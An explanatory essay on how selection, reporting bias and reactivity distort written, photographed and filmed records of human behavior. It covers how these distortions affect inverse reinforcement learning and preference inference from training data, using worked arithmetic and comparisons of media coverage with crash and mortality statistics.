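# Reporting bias and selection in written, filmed and uploaded records of human behavior

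## How behavior becomes a record and then training data

Text, photographs and video preserve a small part of what people do, and that part differs systematically from the rest. Writers skip what their readers already know, people who take pictures keep the ones they like, and some people act differently once they notice a camera. Social scientists worry about these effects because they use such records to estimate how whole populations live and think. AI developers have the same problem because they train language, image and video models on very large collections of these records, and much of what a model learns about ordinary human behavior comes from them. This problem is called selection bias, the distortion that arises when some cases are more likely than others to enter a dataset.

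A state photo laboratory in socialist Hungary gives a simple example of how records are selected. Customers of Főfotó Vállalat could tick a box on the order form to get all of their pictures or "only the good ones". If they chose only the good ones, the machine operators threw away the blurred or overexposed prints. Zuckerman and McGrady (2026) heard this story from an archivist, Zsuzsa Zadori, and retell it in *The Quotidian Web and the Accidental Archive*. Media researchers later rescued some of the rejects from the garbage, and an archive in Budapest now keeps them, about 100,000 still on uncut rolls. The pictures show the insides of late-socialist homes, including a woman in a flowered apron in front of patterned curtains, faux tiger rugs, and a wall-sized photograph of a waterfall.

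Zuckerman and McGrady call this an accidental archive, meaning that nobody assembled it for posterity. It is more filtered than it looks. The catalogue entry, Blinken OSA Archivum's *Amateur Photographs*, lists the typical subjects as children, holidays at Lake Balaton, family events and houses that the owners were building themselves at weekends, so people had already chosen what to photograph. A second description of the holding, Blinken OSA Archivum's *Private Photos from Hungary (320-2-2)*, adds that the discarded stock included unclaimed prints and, most probably, censored ones.

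Still, the laboratory's own rule probably did little to distort the mix of subjects, because a magenta cast has little to do with what the people in the picture were doing. If the operators had thrown out every picture of a quarrel, Hungarian albums would have given a false idea of family life, and collecting more albums would not have corrected it.

### One dinner on its way to a training set

Suppose a woman comes home on a Tuesday and cooks lentils and rice. The dinner has to seem like an event to her before she will mention it to anyone, and a dinner like yesterday's hardly does. Then she has to write about it or film it, and the great majority of dinners are never recorded. If she films, she may clear the counter first. She edits out the twenty minutes of simmering and the spilled lentils, then publishes the result or leaves it on her phone.

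*TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019) lists the errors that arise between human conduct and an online dataset. It is meant for social scientists who use posts in place of surveys, but several of its categories fit the dinner. *Platform affordances error* covers how a site's design and customs shape what people leave there. For example, a character limit shortens the account of the meal, and a site that offers only positive feedback discourages opinions likely to be unpopular. *Platform coverage error* is the mismatch between the people on a site and the people someone wants to know about. A cook without an account leaves no record of dinner there, but neither does a cook who has an account and never posts, and nobody can tell the two apart from the outside.

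Once a video is public, people still have to find it. Zuckerman and McGrady cite a 2022 figure that recommendations drive almost three-quarters of YouTube's traffic, and their own group's random sample put the median video at 41 views. Only about 4% of videos have more than 10,000. How much this affects a training set depends on how the developer collects videos. Collecting them through rankings and links favors the videos that rank highly, a bias that random sampling avoids.

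Collection introduces its own errors. Sen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants every search-engine query about the US president and looks for the word "Trump". The results include queries about trump cards and leave out those that say "the president" or "Donald". If younger people favor those words, the search misses younger people. Sen and colleagues note that the researcher can remove irrelevant queries later but can't recover the missing ones without collecting again. Filtering training data after collection also only removes material. A filter that keeps fluent prose and sharp footage would drop a post reading "lentils again" and a dim video of a stove. Developers also mix their sources at different rates, so a model trains on some material much more often than its share of the files would suggest.

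The inclusion rate of a behavior is the probability that one instance of it is recorded and ends up in the training data. A low inclusion rate does not by itself bias the data. If one dinner in a million reached the dataset regardless of what was served, the dataset would still give a fair idea of what people eat. Bias arises when inclusion rates differ, for example when a birthday cake is far more likely to be included than a plate of lentils.

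### Leaving out the obvious

In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Grice (1975) offered an explanation of why speakers leave so much unsaid. He treated conversation as a cooperative effort in which people observe certain maxims, mostly from habits they learned in childhood. The first half of his maxim of quantity is that speakers should say as much as the exchange requires. The second half, which is the one that matters for records, is "Do not make your contribution more informative than is required." Grice compared this to mending a car, where a good helper hands over four screws when four are needed, not two or six.

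Grice doubted that a separate maxim against saying too much was needed, since doing so might merely waste time and the maxim "Be relevant" might already cover it. But he also noticed that surplus information can mislead, because listeners look for the point of it. In one of his examples, somebody asks how a friend is getting on in a new job at a bank and hears that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. That is true of nearly everyone who works in a bank, but saying it suggests that prison was a real prospect. Similarly, writing "I cooked dinner and nobody was ill afterwards" suggests that illness was a real possibility, so people have a reason beyond the effort of typing to leave out such ordinary facts. Later theorists have argued over the foundations of Grice's maxims. Wilson and Sperber, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* recounts, want to derive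 them from more general principles of relevance. On either account, people have little reason to tell people what they already know.

Much of the work on software that extracts general knowledge from text assumed that the more often people write about something, the more often it happens or the truer it is. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme used the term reporting bias for the gap between reality and its description. For example, "murdered" is more common in web text than "breathed". People mention that a man has one leg or that a pencil is blue, but usually not that a man has two legs or that a pencil is yellow. They also usually leave out what readers can infer, such as that someone who paid for a book then owned it.

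Whether people mention something depends on more than how rare it is, so a reader can't assume that whatever is mentioned is rare and whatever is omitted is common. Gordon and Van Durme suggest that people also report what they care about, even when it is no surprise, such as the homes lost in a forest fire, and leave out unusual things that are trivial, such as a scratch on the left bicep. Genre matters too, since a sports page over-reports matches and a recipe mentions the boiling water that a diary would omit.

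Writing still implies some facts that are too obvious to state. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that the speaker has two legs, and "I hadn't slept in days" presupposes that people normally sleep daily. A model trained on such sentences could learn a good deal that nobody states outright, though how much it does learn is an empirical question.

Captions on images show the same habit. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) observe that a person is more likely to caption a photograph "at the game today!" than to report that it shows 37 people standing behind a field. They searched LAION-2B, a web collection of image captions used to train vision models, for spatial terms such as "right of", checked a sample of the matches by hand, and estimated that only 0.1% of the captions correctly describe a spatial relation in the image. They argue that collecting more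 captions does not help, because people follow the same habits when writing them.

Annotators report more details when the instructions ask for them. For the same images, the instructions used for two newer datasets produced two to three times as many mentions of number and position as those used for an older one. The annotators could evidently see how many cats there were and where, but they needed a reason to mention it.

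### Choosing what to show, and acting for the camera

Reporting bias doesn't depend on vanity, since even a candid person doesn't write about eating lentils if the meal seems too ordinary to mention. Self-presentation, which means choosing what to show others in order to make a certain impression, is separate and can have the opposite effect. Eating cereal over the sink at midnight is odd enough to be worth telling, but many people would rather not tell it. Sen and colleagues describe a political version, in which conservative users say less about their opinions on a platform they think is unwelcoming.

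The motive for display is weaker in some parts of the internet than a regular viewer would guess. When Zuckerman and McGrady's group watched randomly sampled YouTube videos, they found classified ads, homework assignments, condominium board meetings and family birthdays. Many of the uploaders weren't seeking a broad audience, and ten views could be enough for a board meeting. Display should therefore distort a collection of popular videos more than a random one, though families still choose which birthdays to film and which parts to post.

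Reactivity is a change in behavior caused by being observed or recorded. *The Critical Role of Consumers in the Prevention of Foodborne Diseases*, an ethnographic study of how Italian families handle food at home, lists "saving face" among the possible distortions of its own method. *Observe Before You Leap*, an article on observation as a research method, describes work by P.V. Ram and colleagues, who found 35% more handwashing when an observer was present than when only a motion sensor inside a bar of soap recorded it.

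Cameras may disturb people less. *Evaluating the impact of video cameras on participant behaviour in research* (Herath, Kulas and colleagues, 2026) pooled nine studies and found that 15% of participants said the camera had changed their behavior. This is a rough estimate at best, because it relies on self-reports and the results varied widely between studies.

Sen and colleagues say online traces have the advantage of being typically nonreactive, because the people who leave them don't know that a researcher will read them. That is true of researchers, but someone who posts a cooking video knows that viewers will see it. They may clean the kitchen before filming, and the video then shows their usual kitchen no more accurately than if they had cleaned it for a researcher.

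Selection leaves real dinners in the record in the wrong proportions, and someone who knew the inclusion rates could in principle correct them by reweighting. Reweighting can't correct for reactivity, because it can't turn a dinner that was changed by being recorded into the dinner that would otherwise have happened.

### Reading wants from deeds

Some AI methods use records of behavior to infer what people want. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer gives a program a reward and the program searches for the behavior that earns the most of it. Inverse reinforcement learning instead starts with examples of behavior and searches for the reward that would explain them. If a man walks past the nearest café every morning to reach one further on, the program infers that something about the second café is worth the extra walk to him.

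People make mistakes and have moods, so designers usually assume that choices are noisy. One common form of this assumption, the Boltzmann choice model, supposes that people choose better options exponentially more often than worse ones. Frequency then indicates preference, so someone who cooks on eight evenings out of ten and orders in on the other two must, other things being equal, prefer cooking.

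Other things are often not equal, even in a complete record. She may cook because she can't afford to order in. A careful designer can partly account for that by telling the program which options she had and what they cost. The method has no similar built-in remedy for a record that is itself a selection, because it takes the eight and the two as given. If the record contains only the dinners she posted, the program will infer that she likes whatever she tends to post. It will assign lentils a low value because she never thought them worth mentioning, and the candlelit dinner a high one because she was proud of it. It will also infer that she cares about a spotless counter even when she is alone on a Tuesday. Her posts would look the same whether she disliked lentils or ate them every night without mentioning them.

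A language model learns to predict the next word without explicitly carrying out this calculation. Somebody makes the inference when they treat the model's estimate of what is usual as a guide to what people want.

### What someone wants to know from the record

How much damage selection and editing do depends on how the record is used. Someone may use it to learn what people value, how to do a task well, or how prevalent a behavior is, meaning the share of people or occasions for which it occurs. A video of someone making an omelette could serve as evidence for any of these, and the same editing affects each use differently.

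Selecting for success, the rule on the Hungarian order form, distorts estimates of how common a behavior is because it leaves out failures. Archaeologists at Pompeii were selective in a similar way, for a long time following the taste of wealthy travelers for grand houses and the best works of art. Zuckerman and McGrady point out that much of what archaeologists now know about ordinary meals there comes from humbler remains, including dates, apples and hazelnuts preserved in the sewers and lists of expenses that residents scratched on walls.

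The harm from leaving out failures is easier to miss when a model is learning people's values. Failed attempts are evidence of what people want. If a man badly wants to bake his own bread but fails nine times out of ten, he will post one loaf, and a model that judges his preferences by counting loaves will underestimate how much he wants to bake. Published successes are useful evidence of what people admire, because they show what people are willing to be seen with, but they are a poor guide to how people trade those things off against sleep or money.

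The same selection can help when the goal is to learn how to do a task well. Someone learning to make omelettes needs good examples and does not need to know how often omelettes stick to the pan. But reporting bias still removes the steps that every cook takes for granted, such as holding the pan by its handle. Editing out every failure also removes the recoveries, including what a practiced cook does when the egg sticks.

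## What can be inferred in principle from selected records

Suppose people arrive on time on 80% of occasions and late on 20%. Late arrivals are more interesting to report, so 10% of them end up in a dataset, compared with 1% of punctual arrivals. Out of 1,000 arrivals, the dataset then contains 20 of the 200 late ones and 8 of the 800 punctual ones. Late arrivals make up 20 of the 28 recorded cases, or 71%, so someone who treated the dataset as representative would conclude that people are usually late.

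The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is general. Let p(b) stand for the true share of a behavior b, and s(b) for its inclusion rate. The recorded share q(b) is then

q(b) = p(b)s(b) / Σ p(x)s(x)

where the sum runs over all the behaviors in question and only serves to make the shares add up to one. It drops out when one recorded share is divided by another, which makes odds easier to work with:

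q(b)/q(x) = [p(b)/p(x)] × [s(b)/s(x)]

If the true odds of late to punctual arrivals are 1 to 4, and late arrivals are ten times as likely to enter the dataset, the recorded odds are 10 to 4. With equal inclusion rates, however low, the recorded odds would match the true odds.

The inclusion rate s(b) is the product of the chances of getting through each stage on the way to the dataset, so four stages that each favor late arrivals by a factor of 1.8 are enough to produce a roughly tenfold difference in inclusion rates.

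### From recorded shares to inferred wants

In the Boltzmann choice model, the share of occasions on which people choose b is proportional to exp(βU(b)), where U(b) is how much they value b and β is how reliably they pick the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) argue for this form because it is the distribution that adds no further assumptions when a modeler knows only how far, on average, a person's choices fall short of the best available.

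Putting this model into the formula for the recorded share gives

q(b) ∝ exp(βU(b)) × s(b) = exp(β[U(b) + (1/β) ln s(b)])

A program that doesn't account for selection will infer that the utility of behavior b is U(b) + (1/β) ln s(b), plus a constant that is the same for every behavior and doesn't affect choices.

With β = 1, the true advantage of being on time is ln 4, or +1.39. Selection adds ln(1/10), or −2.30, so the program's estimate is −0.92, which implies that people prefer to be late. A scheduling assistant that relied on this estimate would book its user on the later train.

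Because of the factor 1/β, selection distorts the inferred advantage most when people choose least consistently. If the true advantage stays at 1.39 but β rises to 5, people are late only about once in a thousand arrivals. The same tenfold difference in inclusion rates then lowers the inferred advantage to 0.93, which is too small but has the right sign. An observer can still infer the direction of a strong, consistent preference despite considerable selection, but probably not that of a mild one, such as a slight preference for lentils over pasta.

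Economists use the same logarithm in models of choice. A model of where people travel may have thousands of possible destinations, so analysts fit it on a sample of them. McFadden showed in 1978 that the estimates still converge on the right values if the analyst adds the logarithm of a sampling probability to each option's utility while fitting the model. *A Bayesian perspective on sampling of alternatives* (Dekker and Bansal, 2021) sets out the proof, which uses Bayes' rule. If every option has the same sampling probability, the correction cancels out. Analysts can make the correction because they drew the sample themselves and know the probabilities, whereas nobody drew the records on the internet with known probabilities.

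### Adding an audience

The formula so far assumes that recording leaves behavior alone. To allow for reactivity, let A(b) stand for how much being watched adds to the appeal of b, or takes away from it. The program then infers

U(b) + A(b) + (1/β) ln s(b) + constant

Suppose that being filmed adds 0.5 to the appeal of punctuality, with β = 1 as before. People then arrive on time on 87% of the filmed occasions, late arrivals fall from 71% of the record to 60%, and the inferred advantage of punctuality rises from −0.92 to −0.42. The record is closer to the truth because two errors partly offset each other, but this can't be detected from the record alone. Reweighting by the inclusion rates would correct only for selection, leaving U + A. Separating U from A requires a comparison with people who don't know they are being watched.

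An audience can also make behavior more informative. In *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026), 59 online participants moved around a grid with three possible goals. Some were paid for reaching the right goal, and others according to how well a partner who saw their moves did afterwards. Participants showing a partner the goal took the route that best revealed it on 1.82 of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for those just doing the task. In a second experiment, some colored tiles were safe and others lost participants points. Those showing a partner the tiles took detours across the safe colors and looped back and forth between them. A standard inverse reinforcement learning program learned the values of the tiles more accurately from these routes than from the efficient routes of those just doing the task.

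Their model explains the result by assuming that a demonstrator chooses a path according to how well an observer could work out the reward from it. That assumption suits a teacher. In their example, a cook showing a novice how to prepare chicken makes sure the novice sees the hand-washing. A program trained on such lessons would correctly learn that cooks care about clean hands, but would badly overestimate how often they wash them. A cook who films to impress strangers isn't trying to convey the true reward, so the benefit that Ho and colleagues found may not carry over to most posted videos.

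### Why the record alone fixes nothing

Perhaps a clever enough analyst could work backwards from the recorded shares to the true ones. The formula rules this out. Take any true shares p that give at least some weight to every behavior in the record. For each behavior, set

s(b) = c × q(b)/p(b)

where c is a positive number small enough to keep every rate at or below 1. Then p(b)s(b) equals c × q(b), these products add up to c, and dividing by c gives back q(b) exactly. Every such p therefore fits the record perfectly, given suitable inclusion rates.

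In the example, a record with 71% late arrivals is consistent with people being on time 99% of the time, if late arrivals are about 250 times as likely to enter the dataset, and also with people being late 99% of the time, if punctual arrivals are about 40 times as likely to enter. The second possibility is absurd, but an analyst needs knowledge from outside the record to rule it out. Statisticians call such data missing not at random, which means that whether a case is missing depends on the unobserved value itself.

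Collecting more data only measures q more precisely. Tudball, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *An Interval Estimation Approach to Sample Selection Bias*, make the same point about surveys and add that researchers can rarely detect the bias from the sample alone. One of their examples is UK Biobank, a health study with more than 500,000 observations, whose participants differ from other Britons in education, health, age and where they live. Some studies using these data found that moderate drinking protects people from early death, but other researchers replied that the effect may arise because healthy people and moderate drinkers are both more likely to take part. UK Biobank has no individual data on nonparticipants, so nobody can estimate the weights that would settle the question.

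Inverse reinforcement learning is somewhat ambiguous even with a complete record. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several reward functions often fit the data equally well, no matter how much data there is. Some of that ambiguity is harmless, like the additive constant above. The ambiguity from selection is worse because it can reverse the order of two options.

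A second selected record doesn't resolve it either. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) criticizes the usual practice of pooling all demonstrations as though people had produced them under the same conditions. Its method assumes that the same preferences lie behind all the demonstrations, but fits separate parameters to those people gave unprompted and those they gave after someone directed their attention to a neglected feature. Suppose an analyst likewise separates blog posts from dashcam footage. If both describe the same population, dividing one set of recorded shares by the other cancels p and leaves only the ratio of the two inclusion rates. The analyst can learn from this ratio how selection differs between blogs and dashcams, but not how often people are late.

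That changes if one of the two sources is a benchmark, an independent measurement of the same behavior such as a probability survey or a sensor. If timestamps from office doors show that 20% of arrivals are late and the blog posts show 71%, then bloggers are about ten times as likely to report a late arrival as a punctual one.

Prior knowledge of what people want can serve a similar purpose. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) proposes using tasks where the designer already knows the goal to learn how people's choices go wrong, then using that to interpret tasks where the goal is unknown. A designer who is sure that people prefer to be on time can see that an inferred advantage of −0.92 must be wrong. But to correct the estimate for another behavior, the designer has to assume that selection works the same way there, and people may post about dinner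 for reasons that have little to do with why they post about lateness.

### What a bound buys, and what survives without one

Often nobody knows the inclusion rates but somebody can defend a limit on how far apart they are. Suppose that no inclusion rate exceeds another by more than a factor K. The odds formula then gives

(1/K) × q(b)/q(x) ≤ p(b)/p(x) ≤ K × q(b)/q(x)

so the true odds lie within a factor K of the recorded odds. The recorded odds of late to punctual arrivals are 2.5. With K = 10, the true odds are somewhere between 0.25 and 25, and the true share of late arrivals is between 20% and 96%. That range does contain the truth, at its very edge, but it is nearly useless. An analyst who assumed K = 2 would get a tidier range of 56% to 83%, and it would be wrong.

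If the inclusion rates of two behaviors differ by at most a factor of K, the one recorded more often is actually more common whenever the recorded odds exceed K. For example, if a dataset contains a thousand times as many people eating with cutlery as with their feet, and eating with cutlery is at most a hundred times as likely to be recorded, then it is at least ten times as common. In the Boltzmann model, the error in any inferred advantage is at most (1/β) ln K.

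Tudball and colleagues study a more general version of the problem that covers averages and other statistics. They credit Aronow and Lee with an earlier interval that needs only limits on the selection probabilities, but say it is often implausibly wide. They narrow it with outside information, such as a survey's response rate or census averages. The value of K must also come from outside the record, because the proof above shows that any large enough K fits the record.

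Some comparisons can be made without bounds. Suppose that 20% of arrivals in a city are late and 10% in a small town, and that in both places late arrivals are ten times as likely to enter the dataset. The recorded shares would be 71% and 53%, both far too high. But the recorded odds of lateness would still be 2.25 times as high in the city as in the town, which is the true ratio, because the tenfold factor cancels. Researchers who recruit sick and healthy people separately rely on the same cancellation. *The role of the geometric mean in case-control studies* (2022) traces it to work by Cornfield and colleagues in 1951, and warns that this kind of sampling can only narrow effects averaged over a whole population to a range.

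A trend over time can still be inferred for the same reason, as long as the ratio of inclusion rates stays constant. That ratio would change if lateness became more embarrassing, or if a platform began to promote stories about delayed trains.

No method of this kind can recover a behavior whose inclusion rate is zero. Suppose that, besides the 1,000 arrivals, there were 500 occasions when people stayed at home unrecorded. The dataset would contain the same 28 cases. Dividing by the inclusion rate would give zero over zero, no finite K would be large enough, and McFadden's correction requires positive probabilities. Since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, the program would infer that staying at home is infinitely unattractive. Rates close to zero also cause problems in practice. According to *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), when a collision was half a second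 away, two models that generate future driving scenes depicted it in only 9% and 12% of cases.

### Gaps inside a demonstration and mistakes about the options

Several methods for inverse reinforcement learning can handle incomplete data, but they only fill gaps within recorded demonstrations. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Missing Data* (Mai, Low and colleagues, 2019) covers routes with missing stretches, such as when a car loses its GPS signal. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations* (Shahryari and Doshi, 2017), a program must work out a patrolling robot's route partly from the sound of its movement. The method treats the robot's unseen positions and actions as hidden data to estimate.

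Information that people acted on can be missing too. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe doctors who give one treatment to the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and another to the rest. If the dataset leaves out blood pressure, a standard program rates the second treatment as better and counts the doctors as wrong a quarter of the time. Their method estimates how much unrecorded information would be needed to make the doctors' choices look optimal.

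These are useful repairs. When a stretch of a car's route is missing, the points on either side constrain what happened in between, but nothing similar constrains the dinners that nobody posted.

A related error is to misjudge which options people had. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she never noticed the cheaper pack. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging and paying more. They simulated people choosing paths through small grids with lava, while a robot interpreted each choice as if the person had a different set of options. They scored the robot by its regret, the reward it lost compared with a robot that knew the real options.

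Most of these mistakes did little harm, and median regret was zero in every condition. When the best option was actually open to the person, mean regret was close to zero. It was 0.23 when the robot's set contained everything the person could do plus a better option the person lacked. Mean regret rose to 2.06, because of a few very bad cases, when the robot's set included a better option than any the person had and also left out some options the person did have. If the person's choice is the worst one in the robot's set, the robot learns the opposite of what the person prefers.

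Selection could easily produce that combination. An office worker might have only two options, a sandwich at her desk or no lunch, and choose the sandwich. A program that builds its list of lunch options from posted photographs will include restaurant meals and picnics, which she could not have had. It may also leave out skipping lunch, because nobody photographs a skipped lunch. The sandwich would then be the worst option on the program's list, although it was the better of her two real options. Freedman and colleagues suggest erring on the side of assuming too many options, which would help here only if someone thought to add "no lunch".

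Economists have worked on hidden options since Manski included them in a general model of choice in 1977. According to *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* (2026), separating tastes from hidden options has usually meant restricting one or the other, or relying on special variation in the data. *Discrete Choice under Risk with Limited Consideration* (2019) goes further than most work, recovering the distribution of tastes under almost any process by which people consider some options and overlook others. It assumes that a single number for each person governs their preferences, and that the order of any two options switches only once as that number rises. It also needs observed variation that is independent of people's tastes. These requirements suit some risky choices about money better than posts about everyday choices such as dinner.

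### Treating publication as a choice

Selection can also be informative, because people's decisions about what to post are evidence of what they value. Jeon and colleagues offer a way to use this evidence by treating human behavior as a choice from a set of options that may never have been stated. For example, someone who switches a robot off could have let it carry on, so the robot should infer that whatever it was about to do was worse than stopping.

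They extend this to what they call meta-choice, the choice between kinds of feedback. In their simulation, a person watching a robot near lava could either correct its path or switch it off. If every available correction led through lava, switching off was the sensible response, and a program that took into account the person's decision not to make a correction became more confident that lava was bad. It lost less reward than a program that ignored the alternatives, and the gap widened as the simulated people chose between kinds of feedback more carefully.

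Jeon and colleagues don't discuss publishing, but their model extends to it without much strain. Let V(b) be the value to someone of posting about b, after subtracting the effort, with not posting worth zero. Let β₀ measure how reliably people act on that value. The Boltzmann model then gives

s(b) = exp(β₀V(b)) / (1 + exp(β₀V(b)))

When people post rarely, this is close to exp(β₀V(b)), and a program that ignores selection infers approximately

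U(b) + (β₀/β)V(b) + constant

A record of posts reflects a weighted sum of what people want and what they want to publish, and the spurious term represents the second. In the lateness example, with β₀ = 1, posting about a late arrival is worth about 2.4 more than posting about a punctual one.

Whether that helps depends on how V relates to U. If people post about the things they enjoy most, V rises with U, and selection exaggerates their preferences without reordering them. Something similar can help programs that learn from a fixed log of past behavior. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a "positive data bias" in logs that come only from competent policies, where staying close to the logged behavior can work well even if the program has the wrong reward. If people hide what they enjoy, V falls as U rises, and the record can reverse their preferences. People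 may also post for reasons that have little to do with U. Lateness makes a better story than punctuality, for example, so posts about being late are almost no evidence of whether anyone likes it.

Publication reveals what people want others to see, which matches what they want only in some areas of life. A designer who wants a model to learn people's ideals could reasonably treat a wish to be seen as generous as a value in itself, and as a better guide than a bank statement to how a person would like to live. This would not be reasonable for a designer who wants the model to learn people's trade-offs.

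In practice, a developer who collects posts never sees the dinners that people decided not to post, whereas the robot in the lava simulation has access to the alternatives and is present when the person declines them. Without a count of the unposted dinners, the developer cannot estimate s(b), and so cannot separate V from U. Some uploads also aren't considered choices. Jeon and colleagues found that when their simulated people picked a kind of feedback at random, a program that treated the pick as informative did badly, and they advise against making that assumption in such cases. A condominium board that uploads its meetings out of routine probably reveals little about its values by doing so.

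All of these calculations use how often a behavior appears and ignore what people write about it. People who post about being late are often complaining or apologizing, and a single apology is decent evidence that the writer would rather have been on time. A language model trained on the text of such posts could learn that, even though late arrivals outnumber punctual ones in its data. The reversed sign is therefore a bigger danger for methods that infer wants from frequencies than for methods that learn from what people say. But people choose their words for an audience too, and someone who doesn't mind being late may apologize just as warmly to avoid seeming rude.

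## Counts of events in text compared with how often they happen

Writers mention lateness far more than punctuality. In roughly a trillion words of web text that Google collected around 2006, "was late" appears 368,922 times and "was on time" 23,997 times, a ratio of about 15 to 1. Gordon and Van Durme took these figures from Google's published list of short word sequences and their frequencies. They use the most direct way to measure reporting bias, which is to compare how often a large collection of text mentions an event with how often the event happens.

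Hardly anyone keeps a tally of everyday events, so Gordon and Van Durme mostly choose comparisons that need no measurement. People breathe out as often as they breathe in, but "inhaled" occurs almost six times as often as "exhaled". Nearly everyone has eyes and a spleen, but phrases such as "my eyes" and "her eye" occur about 390 times as often as the same phrases with "spleen". "Murdered" occurs 2.8 million times, compared with 725,000 for "breathed" and 610,000 for "hugged". Most races have at least as many losers as winners, yet "won the race" occurs 66,011 times and "lost the race" 10,430. Embarrassment about losing can't be the whole explanation, because neutral phrases such as "ran in the race" and "entered the race" occur only 22,512 times in total.

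Phrase counts include some irrelevant uses. "It was late when we left" counts as lateness, and "inhaled steroids" counts as breathing in. Gordon and Van Durme also report counts from Knext, a program that parses sentences and turns them into general claims. Knext extracted the claim that a person may be late 31,168 times and the claim that a person may be on time 14 times, so irrelevant uses of "late" probably don't explain the gap, though the program may also be worse at recognizing "on time". Knext reverses the order of murder and breathing, with 16,890 extractions for murder and 41,215 for breathing. This is at least partly because it discards claims about murder that don't mention a victim. An analyst's filter can therefore change which of two events looks more common.

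### Mentions per crash

For vehicle crashes, Gordon and Van Durme compared counts of phrases such as "car crash" and "car accident" in text with official US transport statistics for 2006. The last column shows the number of mentions divided by the number of crashes.

| Vehicle | US crashes, 2006 | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 83 | 603,933 | about 7,300 |
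| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |

Motorcycles crashed about 650 times as often as planes per mile traveled, but the text mentions plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

The last column is a rough calculation because it divides mentions in text from all over the world, describing crashes from many years, by the number of crashes in one country in one year. One disaster can also produce thousands of mentions, so the figure for planes can exceed 1 and can't be an inclusion rate. Some mentions describe no particular crash, such as a law firm's advertisement for car accident clients. The count of 83 plane crashes also looks too low to include small private planes, and including them would considerably lower the number of mentions per plane crash.

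Still, a mismatch that affects all three vehicles equally cancels out when one is compared with another. Planes get about 18,000 times as many mentions per crash as cars, so the flaws would have to affect the two very differently to remove that gap. The gap between motorcycles and cars is much less certain, because it is less than sevenfold and motorcycles are a much more common form of transport in some other countries than in the United States.

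Counting several articles about the same crash distorts an estimate of what fraction of crashes anyone wrote about. Those articles all belong in the count when measuring what a language model trains on, though, because developers usually remove copies of the same page but not different articles about the same crash.

### Why some things get mentioned

Gordon and Van Durme offer five hypotheses about reporting. The first four are that people leave out what others already expect, report what they value even when it is unsurprising, and leave out unusual but trivial facts, and that these tendencies vary by genre.

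Surprise and value both affect how often people mention hair color. People often mention brown hair when describing someone, even though it is very common. But "brown hair" appears only about 1.6 times as often in the text as "red hair", although far fewer people have red hair.

The fifth hypothesis is that some knowledge almost never appears in writing because people acquire it before they can talk or along with language. Nobody needs to write that people can't walk through walls or that a person who dies is then dead.

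These explanations are plausible, but Gordon and Van Durme illustrate them with examples and don't test them. Together they are flexible enough to fit almost any count. If writers often mention a common event, we can say it is important to people, and if they ignore a rare one, we can say it is trivial. A proper test would have people rate events for surprise and importance before anyone counted the mentions.

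### News coverage and causes of death

Governments count deaths much more carefully than everyday behavior such as hugging, so researchers have repeatedly compared causes of death with news coverage. The latest comparison is Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025), which covers the United States in 2023. It includes the 12 leading causes of death plus homicide, drug overdoses and terrorism, which together accounted for 76% of all deaths. The researchers took the death counts mainly from official statistics and counted articles from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the Fox News website.

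Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of the deaths in this group but received 7% of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism received more than half. In the *New York Times*, homicide's share of the coverage was 43 times its share of deaths. Terrorism, which killed 16 people in the United States that year, had a share of the coverage over 18,000 times its share of deaths. The mix of topics was similar at all three outlets, despite their different politics.

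Acisu (2025), in a methods note with the same title, explains how the team counted articles. Each article had to contain several related keywords, which excluded passing mentions such as the cause of death in an obituary. Articles about causes or prevention counted too, so a story on insulin prices went under diabetes. Stories about terrorism in conflicts counted as terrorism, which matters a good deal because Hamas attacked Israel in 2023. The multiple for terrorism compares worldwide coverage with American deaths, the same mismatch as in the crash table.

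The multiple also depends on rounding. *What do we die of?* (2025), in the Catalan newspaper *Ara*, gives terrorism's share of *New York Times* coverage as 18%. Dividing that by 16 deaths out of about 2.35 million gives roughly 26,000, so the published multiple seems to rest on a share of deaths rounded up to 0.001%. The figures for heart disease and cancer are much more reliable. The team repeated the count with more than 200 US news sources and got similar results, apart from more coverage of cancer and COVID-19 and slightly less of terrorism. Counting articles with a single mention also made little difference to the overall results.

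Earlier studies used other methods and found the same kind of gap. A 1979 study by Combs and Slovic, quoted in Seenthis' *Charting Death*, found about three times as many newspaper articles on homicide as on all diseases, although diseases killed almost 1,000 times as many people. Frost, Frank and Maibach (1997), in *Relative risk in the news media*, measured the amount of text on each cause of death. Heart disease got 33% of the text that its share of deaths would predict, tobacco got 23%, and illicit drugs got 1,740%.

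Isch studied 823,406 articles published between 1999 and 2020, according to Gardiner and Allan in *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading Causes of Death*. In *Death in the news*, he reports one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease, one for about every three homicides, and 36 for every death from terrorism. He also found that articles on chronic illness mostly recommended changes in personal behavior, while those on violence more often discussed policy. Reweighting articles by topic would not remove that difference.

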